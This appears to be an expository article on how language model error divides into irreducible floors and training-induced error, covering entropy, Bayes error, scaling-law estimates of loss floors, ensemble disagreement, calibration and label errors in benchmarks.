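# Irreducible error floors and training-induced error in language models

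## What does it mean to call a language model's error irreducible?

A language model is a statistical model of text that assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. A program uses those probabilities to write sentences, picking one word after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and all sometimes produce wrong answers, such as a false date, a wrong count of the letters in a word, or a reference to a book that does not exist.

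Some language model errors come from limits outside the training recipe. Text is partly unpredictable, some facts never reached the training data, and a model of finite size cannot store everything. Other errors exist because of what developers trained or scored the model to do. An error is irreducible if nobody can remove it while some stated condition stays fixed, such as the wording of the question, the training data or the size of the model. An error floor is the lowest error reachable under such a condition. Training-induced error is error that a different objective, reward or training procedure would remove with the same data and model size.

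### Loss on text and wrong answers

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the words that actually came next get higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. (Models really work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for the theory.)

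Pretraining reduces a model's cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next word, averaged over the words of a text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the model gave the actual next word a probability of 1/2, the loss on that word is 1 bit; if it gave 1/8, the loss is 3 bits.

A language model can incur loss without making a mistake, because some text could fairly have gone more than one way. Loss can also come from misunderstanding the text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) illustrates this second possibility with a classic sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, but language models of around 2016 split about evenly between the councilmen and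 the demonstrators. Such a model incurs one bit of loss and answers wrongly about half the time. The whole bit is avoidable, since the human reader has no uncertainty. Arora and Goyal base their theory on this link between avoidable loss and wrong answers, which they mostly assume rather than prove. They posit that a model's average loss on suitable multiple-choice questions about a passage stays within a small factor, such as 1.1, of its avoidable loss on the passage itself.

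### The entropy of text

To separate avoidable from unavoidable loss, write p(w) for the true probability that the next word is w, meaning how often human writers would continue the passage that way, and q(w) for the model's probability. The expected loss at that position is the sum of p(w) log 1/q(w) over all words. Since log 1/q(w) equals log 1/p(w) plus log p(w)/q(w), the sum splits in two:

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

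cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true distribution

The entropy term does not contain q, so no change to the model affects it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the reducible loss. With natural logarithms, log x is at most x − 1, so Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is zero. The divergence is the negative of the first sum, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p agree.

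Suppose a sentence can continue with one of two words, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model gives each 0.5. The entropy of the true distribution is 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) = 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 bits. The model's loss is 1 bit whichever word comes next. Only the difference of 0.119 bits is reducible, so a perfect model would still have about 88% of this rather poor model's loss.

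Only the total loss can be measured directly, because a corpus records which word came next but not how likely the alternatives were. Arora and Goyal point out that splitting the total therefore requires outside knowledge of how unpredictable the text is, which in their view means asking people. Researchers also estimate the floor by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes. The entropy is a floor only for a given context, because adding the previous chapter or the author's notes to the input makes the next word more predictable on average, or at worst no less so.

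### Bayes error and the decoding rule

Counting errors instead of bits gives a different floor. In their 1996 textbook *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi define the Bayes error as the lowest probability of error that any rule can reach from the input alone. If a question has two possible answers, 1 and 0, and η(x) is the probability that 1 is right given the input x, then answering 1 errs with probability 1 − η(x) and answering 0 errs with probability η(x). The best rule therefore picks the more likely answer for every input, and the Bayes error is the average, over all inputs, of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).

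An example in the textbook shows how much the Bayes error depends on what the predictor knows. A student passes a course exactly when three numbers add up to less than 7: average hours of television, beers per day, and an intangible score for laziness and learning difficulties. Each number follows the same exponential distribution. A predictor with all three never errs. Without the intangible score, the Bayes error is 2.00%, and without the beer count as well, it is 2.24%. With no information, the best policy is to predict a pass every time, which errs for 2.96% of students. The students and the pass mark are the same in every case. Discarding information can never lower the Bayes error, as Devroye and colleagues note, and adding information can reduce it to zero.

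In the sentence with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, always choosing the likelier word gives an error rate of 30%, which is the Bayes error. Programs that run language models often sample instead, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Even a perfect model then errs with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The decoding rule, which turns probabilities into words, adds 12 percentage points of error without changing the model's probabilities.

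Sampling from the true distribution can at most double the error of always choosing the more likely answer. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found this limit in 1967 for the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the most similar stored example. With enough examples, the copied answer behaves like an independent draw from the same probabilities as the right answer, as does a sample from a perfect model. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved for all distributions that the rule's error tends to the average of 2η(1 − η), where η is the probability of one of the two answers given the input. He also proved that this average is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error, the error of always choosing the more likely answer. Sampling comes close to doubling the error when the right answer is nearly certain. If the two answers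 have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, sampling errs 1.98% of the time and choosing the more likely answer errs 1% of the time.

A model can reach the lowest possible error rate while its loss is still above the minimum. If it gives the two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, its loss is about 0.989 bits, which is 0.107 above the entropy. But if the program always takes the more likely word, the error rate is exactly 30%, which is already the floor, so reducing the loss further would not lower it. Reducing the loss would help a good deal if the program sampled instead, because this model errs 49.6% of the time when sampled and a perfect one errs 42% of the time.

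In ordinary prose, predicting a different next word from the writer's is usually harmless, but the Bayes error matters for questions with one right answer.

### Why a trained model sits above the floor

Statistical learning theory divides the gap between a trained model and the best possible one by cause. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors. The best predictor of any kind is f\*. The best one that a given family of models can represent is f_F. The member of the family that best fits the n training examples is f_n, and f̃ is the one at which training actually stops. Writing E(f) for the expected loss of a predictor, and averaging over possible training sets:

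E(f̃) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)]

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error occurs when the model family is too weak. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", or the same words beginning with "He", the model predicts from "out of" alone, so it cannot favour "her mind" after the first prompt and "his mind" after the second. If the two prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time, and more training text would not help.

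Estimation error arises when the family contains a good predictor but there is too little data to identify it. Optimization error comes from stopping training before it finds the best fit.

A larger family lowers the approximation error but, for a given number of examples, tends to raise the estimation error. Bottou and Bousquet add that when computing time is the main limit, it can be better to stop short of the best fit and use the time saved to train on more examples. The best result achievable in a fixed amount of computing time may therefore include some optimization error.

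The sum has no term for a wrong objective. The reason lies in the definition of f\*, which Bottou and Bousquet take to be the predictor that minimizes the chosen loss. If that loss is cross-entropy on web text, then f\* reproduces the statistics of web text exactly, popular misconceptions included, and its excess error is zero by construction. A user who wants true answers is measuring something else. Let U(f) be the error that the user cares about, and u\* the predictor that minimizes it. Then

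U(f̃) − U(u\*) = [U(f̃) − U(f\*)] + [U(f\*) − U(u\*)]

The last bracket, U(f\*) − U(u\*), is the error that comes from training a model on one objective when we want it to do well on another. More data, more parameters and longer training all move f̃ towards f\*, but none of them changes this difference. Much training-induced error belongs in this bracket, which is why a model can keep improving on its training objective while still making the same mistakes.

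### Chance, ignorance and calibration

A forecaster may predict a 50% chance of heads because a fair coin is random, or a 50% chance of rain because they haven't checked the weather. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning randomness that remains given the input, and the second kind epistemic, meaning uncertainty that a better-informed model would remove. You can't tell from a single probability which kind it reflects.

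A good forecasting record does not show that a model's remaining error is irreducible. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use the loss identity to show that the average entropy of a fully calibrated language model's predictions is the sum of two terms. The first is chance, the entropy of the next word given the context. The second is ignorance, the information about the next word that the context contains and the model fails to use.

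In the two-word sentence, suppose the first word has probability 0.7 in one type of context and 0.3 in another, and the two types are equally common. A model that cannot tell them apart gives the first word a probability of 0.5 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because the first word does come up half the time over all contexts. Of its 1 bit of uncertainty, 0.881 bits come from chance and 0.119 from failing to tell the contexts apart. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe an extreme case, a predictor that is fully calibrated but almost useless because it ignores the context and always outputs overall word frequencies.

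A common way to look for ignorance is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues warn that this misses errors that all the models share, including those caused by their limited size. Agreement among small models is therefore weak evidence that their remaining error is due to chance.

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it put 70% on an answer, lowering those probabilities would reduce its loss, and training should make such a simple adjustment. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They also claim that pretraining finds these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn, but the support for this is mostly experimental,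 with only partial proofs.

Those experiments sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models were reliably calibrated when they replied with a word or a sentence, but not when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models that had gone through post-training were not reliably calibrated.

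### One wrong birthday, five things held fixed

When researchers call a language model's error irreducible, they usually assume that one or more of these are fixed: the information in the question, the training data, the parameters, the objective, and the scoring rule. An error that can't be removed when one of these is fixed can be removable when a different one is fixed instead.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Suppose the date appears nowhere in the training data.

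| Held fixed | Status of the wrong date | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The information in the question | A floor if the model has no other source and must name a date | A prompt that includes the date, or a web search |
| The training data | A floor if the model must name a date: 364 errors in 365 tries | A document that states the birthday |
| The parameters | Removable at the same size, since storage is not the obstacle | The same document, or permission to abstain |
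| The objective of matching text | Expected, because the text being matched contains dates in such places | Post-training that rewards "I don't know" |
| A score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else | The best policy, since a random date sometimes scores | A penalty for wrong answers |

A birthday is not a matter of chance. In accurate text the person's name settles the date, so the entropy of the answer is zero, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of log₂ 365, about 8.5 bits, all of it reducible by the identity. With the training data fixed, though, no learning procedure can be expected to reduce it. "Reducible loss" means reducible by some better model, which may need data that nobody has supplied. (The probability that the next fact asked about is missing from the data in this way is called the missing mass.)

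Abstaining, by contrast, avoids the error without supplying the missing information. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the scoring rule. Under plain accuracy, a random date scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero. If each wrong answer loses a point, the random date averages −363/365, so abstaining is better.

This partly settles a dispute over whether hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods stated as fact, are inevitable, as several writers have argued. Kalai and colleagues answer in the 2025 paper that they are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a database of fixed questions and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinates. The counterexample works, but such a system would leave most questions unanswered. Their stronger result is that a calibrated model that matches its training text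 must make errors on arbitrary facts missing from its data. Calibrated here means that the model's high-probability statements have about the same total probability under the model as in real text. To avoid those errors, a model has to depart from the statistics of its training text, and pretraining alone does not reward that.

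## How low can next-word prediction loss go, and how much of today's loss is avoidable?

The entropy of a text sets the floor on its loss, but researchers can only estimate it. At first they tested how well people predict text, and now they mostly extrapolate from series of trained models. The estimates are uncertain enough that a twentieth or a fifth of a leading model's loss could be avoidable.

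### Guessing and betting on English

Claude Shannon published the classic estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He showed a person part of a text and had them guess the next character, one of 26 letters or a space, until they were right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. The list of guess counts contains as much information as the passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the passage from it. A list made up mostly of 1s has low entropy, and Shannon used the frequency of each count to bound it. With 100 characters of context, his bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A random string over the same alphabet carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per character.

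Guess counts show how a person ranks the candidates but not how confident the person is. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King measured that confidence by asking people to bet. Before each character, the gambler split all their capital among the 27 candidates, and every unit staked on the right one returned 27. If a fraction q of the capital was on the character that came next, the capital was multiplied by 27q. For a gambler who starts with 1 unit and has S after n characters, log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n equals the average of log₂(1/q), which is the cross-entropy loss that developers measure for language models. Cover and King estimated the entropy at about 1.3 bits per character, but since people are imperfect gamblers, the true value should be lower.

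A language model can make the predictions instead of a gambler. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token (a nat, the unit that natural logarithms give, is 1.44 bits). At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's estimate.

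Zhong and colleagues also try to explain the figure. A reader can divide a story into a few episodes, each episode into smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens, which gives a tree. They model the cuts as random, with at most K pieces at each step, and compute the tree's entropy, which is about 2.5 nats per token for K = 4. They chose K by having language models divide real stories into meaningful chunks and comparing the chunk sizes with the theory. The best fit was K = 3 for human-written children's stories, K = 4 for fiction, and K = 6 for modern poetry. Language models' loss on these genres rises in a similar order.

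The close numerical match may partly depend on the choice of units. A tree records where a text divides but contains no words. Its entropy per unit depends only on K, whereas a model's loss per unit depends on how long the units are. If the tree's smallest units were characters, the theory would still give 2.5 nats per unit at K = 4, but the measured loss would be below 1 nat.

English may have zero entropy per character in the long run. The entropy of a block of m characters can be written as hm + G(m), where h is the long-run rate and G grows more slowly than m. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, notes that whether h is above zero is an open question and that estimates converge extremely slowly. If G grew like the square root of m, for example, the block would have to be four times as long to halve G's contribution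 per character. This makes a slow decline to zero hard to distinguish from a slow decline to a small positive number. Even if h is zero, a model with access to only a limited stretch of text can have a positive loss floor.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Developers usually estimate the floor with a scaling law, a curve that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of training text. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

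L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss from limited model size. It shrinks towards zero as N grows, at a rate set by the exponent a. With a = 0.34, each doubling of the parameters cuts this term by 21%. Similarly, B/D^b is the loss from limited data, and it shrinks towards zero as D grows. E is the loss that remains when both size and data are unlimited, so it is an estimate of the entropy.

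Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, with A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their main model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

A/N^a = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^b = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

On this fit, about 13% of Chinchilla's loss was avoidable, and two thirds of that came from limited data.

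In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked the original fit against data they reconstructed from the original paper. The published parameters matched those data poorly, and their confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The new fit puts E at about 1.82, with A = 482.0, B = 2085.4, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, with values in nats per token.

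| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Avoidable share | 13% | 8% |

The predicted losses differ by less than 2%, but the refit treats about half of the loss that the first fit counted as avoidable as part of the floor. The gap between the predictions grows with scale. For a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's parameters and data, the first fit predicts a loss of 1.75, which is below the second fit's floor.

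Some of the Chinchilla paper's practical advice has proved more robust than its estimate of the loss floor. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. They showed that the key results, including the recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, hold under all three.

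### Delphi and other recent fits

Both Chinchilla fits describe models, text and a tokenizer from 2022. The most informative recent runs are the Delphi suite, which the open-source Marin project released in 2026. Marin trained these models with one recipe, using from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOPs) of training compute. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of the models, the team registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss in advance. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run.

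*Meta Models* (2026) fitted a standard Chinchilla curve to the 81 smaller runs in the same suite and used it to predict the losses of the seven largest. The average error was 0.149 nats, compared with 0.018 for Marin's forecast. The best predictor in the comparison, a general-purpose statistical model trained to correct the Chinchilla curve's errors, was off by 0.009 nats. An error of 0.149 nats is about as large as Chinchilla's entire avoidable loss under Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, although the two suites use different text and tokenizers.

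Forecasting the next model's loss is easier than locating the floor. A curve that falls steeply to a high floor can pass close to the same points as one that falls gently to a low floor, and the two then separate beyond those points. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of runs, including those of Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi, and looked for curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this difference comes from poor optimization, since the standard fits had a fitting error 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But on synthetic data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still gave compute estimates that differed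 by a factor of 75.

The way developers choose their runs can make this worse. Many train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, so that D = kN. If the two exponents are also about equal, the size and data terms collapse into one:

A/N^a + B/(kN)^a = (A + B/k^a)/N^a

The runs then determine only the sum in the last bracket, so they can't show whether a model's avoidable loss comes from too few parameters or too little text. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* that this design makes the fitting problem inherently unstable.

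The form of the loss curve is itself a guess. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) adds the size and data terms together and then raises the sum to a further power, so that the effect of more data depends on the model's size. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the 221 of 245 Chinchilla runs with at most 4 billion parameters, then uses them to predict the loss of the larger models. A power law missed by 1.34% on average, and a curve quadratic in the logarithms of size and data missed by 0.79%. The quadratic predicts better near the data, but it can't be right far beyond it, because it has no floor and eventually either turns upward or falls without limit. A constant term for the floor is still useful because loss does flatten, although it is hard to say at what level. In a separate test in the same paper, a power law without a constant underpredicted the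 loss of a 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats.

### Why a fitted floor is not the entropy

Even a precise value of E would not be the entropy of English, because it holds several things fixed.

The floor depends partly on the text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, at 0.479 nats per byte on a sample of web pages from 2019 and 0.395 on a sample from August 2026. (A byte is nearly always one character in English.) The floor per token also depends on the tokenizer, because longer tokens each carry more information, even when the text is the same. Chinchilla's 1.69 nats per token would be 0.81 bits per character at three characters per token and 0.61 at four. More context lowers the floor.

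A model that has memorized a test passage during training can score below the floor, because it can draw on that memory as well as the context. This is one reason to distrust low losses on old web pages. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of the asymptote on the 2019 sample, 0.437 nats per byte. GLM-4.5-Base, an open Chinese model, scores 0.417 on the same passages. Either the estimate was too high or the model had seen some of the text, and we can't tell which from the loss alone.

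The training recipe also shifts the fitted constant. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues held the training text fixed and asked how low the loss would go with unlimited computing power. Adding parameters and repeating the data, the usual approach, eventually made the loss worse because the models overfitted. With weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small) set 30 times higher than usual, loss fell steadily towards an asymptote as models grew. Averaging several independently trained models gave a lower asymptote on the same text, so the first asymptote was partly due to the training method.

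### How much of today's loss is avoidable?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide the most current estimate, from November 2026. They measured the loss per byte of 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) on 96 passages of web text from August 2026. The models are less likely to have trained on such recent text, and loss per byte can be compared across models with different tokenizers.

They estimated the floor by fitting curves with a single shared floor, E, to 28 groups of models from five families. The best value was 0.317 nats per byte, but floors between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted nearly as well. They lowered the top of this range to 0.334 because DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached that loss, and the floor can't be higher than a loss a model has reached. They say the resulting range shows how sensitive the estimate is to their assumptions. It does not cover every source of error.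 The table shows what these floors imply for five of the models. The first two rows average several training runs.

| Model | Loss, nats per byte | Avoidable if floor is 0.260 | If 0.317 | If 0.334 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.915 | 72% | 65% | 64% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 0.446 | 42% | 29% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.395 | 34% | 20% | 16% |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 26% | 10% | 5% |
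| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 22% | 5% | 0% |

The choice of floor matters a great deal for the best model but hardly at all for a small one, because most of a small model's loss is avoidable whichever floor is used. The last row shows 0% only because the floor is capped at that model's own loss, and a better model would lower the cap.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss is 0.48 bits per byte, which is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character. The comparison is rough because the texts and alphabets differ, and the model has up to about a thousand tokens of context, while Shannon's subjects had at most 100 characters. Still, it suggests that the old figure of about 1 bit per character depended on the people predicting and the context they had, as well as on the language.

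### Visible and invisible ignorance

A different way to study avoidable loss is to compare models with each other. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the predictions of several models, called an ensemble, by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities they give to each word and rescaling so that the results add up to one. The combined prediction has a lower loss than the members have on average. The avoidable loss of a typical member then splits in two:

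average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E)

avoidable loss = visible part + invisible part

The visible part, called the spread, measures how much the members disagree. It is zero when they all make the same predictions. The invisible part is the error that all members share.

In the earlier example, the two possible next words have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the entropy is 0.881 bits. Suppose one model gives the first word a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. Their losses are 0.912 and 1.146 bits, an average of 1.029. Combining their predictions gives each word a probability of 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. The models' average avoidable loss is 0.148 bits, of which 0.029 shows up as disagreement between them and 0.119 can't be detected by comparing their predictions. If both models had assigned each word 0.5, there would have been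 no disagreement, but the 0.119 bits of avoidable loss would have remained.

The researchers measured spread in 72 groups of public models. Some groups differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and usually the order of the data. Others differed in training recipe, and the largest of these paired two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters each. The researchers also trained small models that predict text one character at a time. In every family, spread fell as the number of parameters N grew, roughly as 1/N^γ. The exponent γ was between 0.118 and 0.200 for the public families and 0.082 for the character models. The total avoidable loss fell faster, with exponents of 0.191 to 0.313 for the public families and 0.164 for the character models.

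Because the exponents differ, a growing share of avoidable loss shows up as disagreement between models as they get larger. For Delphi, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the visible part of this loss by 0.63 and the invisible part by 0.47. With the floor at 0.334, the visible share rises from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. For the public families, extrapolating to a trillion parameters with the floor at 0.317 gives a visible share between 17% and 33%. Even at the top of that range, at least two thirds of a large model's avoidable loss would not show up as disagreement with its peers.

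The unknown floor affects the visible share and the exponents for avoidable loss, but not the spread or its exponents, because the spread is a difference between two measured losses. For the Qwen pairs, the projected visible share at a trillion parameters is 17% with the lowest floor and 42% with the highest. The direction of the trend is more certain, because it would reverse only if the floor were below about 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family, and the plausible range starts at 0.26. It is also unclear whether the total avoidable loss or only its invisible part follows a simple power law. Both versions predict the measured losses about equally well, but their predictions diverge for larger models.

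These ensembles take a lot of compute because every member needs its own training run. A method that uses less is to train one model part of the way, then continue it several times with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with their character models and found that the copies disagree far less than independent models do. Their fitted curve predicts that copies sharing the first half of training have about 63% less spread. An ensemble made this way therefore underestimates even the part of the training-induced error that shows up as disagreement between models.

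### Telling chance from ignorance word by word

Average loss over millions of words doesn't show which uncertain predictions a better model would improve. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues addressed this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). The true probabilities are unknown, so they used a much larger model as a stand-in. They counted a small model's uncertainty about the next token as ignorance if the large model was confident, and as chance if the large model was also unsure.

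They then tested whether the small model's internal activity could predict the difference without running the large one. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal values. The probes accurately predicted where the large model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. A second method, which needed no training, put a possible continuation into the prompt and measured how much this changed the model's prediction. A model that lacks a fact should tend to copy the suggestion, while one that has learned that several continuations are plausible should stay uncertain. This method did better than chance but worse than the probes.

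The method's main weakness is its use of a larger model as the reference. If neither model has learned someone's birthday, both will spread probability over many dates, and the method will count the date as random. A stronger reference model would reclassify some of these cases. The method therefore detects only the uncertainty in the small model that the larger model has resolved. If the larger model's confidence is justified, this amount is a lower bound on the small model's avoidable uncertainty.

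Disagreement among models is an alternative signal, but Andreas Kirsch argues in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025) that it can shrink while the errors the models share remain. Suppose each predictor is the average of M smaller models. The variance between such averages is proportional to 1/M, so when the differences are small, doubling M halves the measured disagreement. It does not reduce the errors that all the smaller models share. Kirsch suggests that a large neural network may behave like an average over many smaller networks inside it. Two large networks could then agree closely on a poorly supported answer.

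Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' results support part of this worry. Disagreement shrinks as models grow, but in their data avoidable loss shrinks faster, so disagreement becomes more informative relative to the avoidable loss that remains. They also tested disagreement on individual predictions, using a stronger reference model as Ahdritz and colleagues did. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in distance from the reference, while the entropy of a single model's prediction explained 10% to 27%. A linear probe adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues explained 10% in one family and did worse than always guessing the average in the other three. However, the probes had to predict the size of the gap, which is harder than the task they were designed for, and they had only 1,152 examples to learn from. For the small character models,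 a single model's entropy remained a better guide than disagreement.

### Why a loss floor is not a floor on factual errors

Much of the entropy of text comes from free choice of wording. Suppose people asked for the capital of France reply "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, of course" or "The capital is Paris", each a quarter of the time. A perfect predictor of these replies has a loss of 2 bits per reply and never gives a wrong answer.

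Facts have little weight in the average loss. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name or date, and a model gives the right one a probability of 1/2. Raising that probability to 1 in every case would lower the model's loss by (ln 2)/100, or 0.007 nats per token, which is 0.4% of Chinchilla's loss. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues changed the estimate of the floor, E, by 18 times as much, so a large improvement in factual accuracy could change the loss by less than the uncertainty about E.

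Loss and accuracy can also improve at different times. Marin Community reports that below about 10²¹ FLOPs, Delphi models stay near chance on the benchmarks it tracks while the probabilities they give to the right answers improve smoothly. Conversely, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes earlier experiments on generative models in which performance on a later classification task kept improving as the original loss levelled off towards its irreducible constant.

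A model whose loss reached the floor would still make factual errors, because text sampled from it would repeat popular misconceptions as often as writers do.

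## How much error comes from wrong labels and ambiguous questions?

A test score measures agreement with an answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and a better model should still give it. Some questions have more than one defensible answer, so even experts would lose marks on them. False statements in the training data are a separate problem, because they can make the model itself wrong. Label noise means wrong or disputed answers in either tests or training data.

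### The ceiling set by a wrong key

Suppose 6% of a test's keys are wrong. A model that is always right scores 94%, because it disagrees with every wrong key. More generally, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the rate at which it matches the wrong keys. Then

score = (1 − e)a + em

With e = 0.06, a score of 97% requires m to be at least 0.5, even if a = 1. A model that reproduces half of the key's mistakes has probably seen the key or the source it came from. But it may also share a misconception with whoever wrote the key, and it can match the key by luck on faulty questions that have two right answers or none.

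Wrong keys account for a larger share of measured error as models improve. With e = 0.06 and m = 0, a model that gets half of the sound questions right has a measured error of 53%, about a ninth of which comes from wrong keys. A model that gets 97% of the sound questions right has a measured error of 8.8%, more than two thirds of which comes from wrong keys.

### Audits of older tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels are wrong in ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Checking every label by hand is expensive, so they used a program to flag labels that looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions, then showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of a dataset's labels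 were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, was 5.8%. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

The best-known audit of a language-model benchmark covers MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49% of all its questions were faulty. The figure for virology was 57%, mostly because of wrong answer keys. Other questions lacked necessary information, such as one in econometrics that refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

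When models reach about 95% on a test, developers often assume that the remaining errors are label noise and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from fifteen older tests. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and relabelled or removed the faulty ones. On SVAMP, which contains simple word problems, this cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, they removed 26 of 300 questions and relabelled one, and average errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But on Winograd WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, average errors fell only from 16.6 to 15.0.

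The assumption was therefore about half right for GSM8K and mostly wrong for Winograd WSC. Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of an exact division, and did so 20% of the time on constructed problems whose answer was a prime number. The method can miss a faulty question if every model agrees with the answer key.

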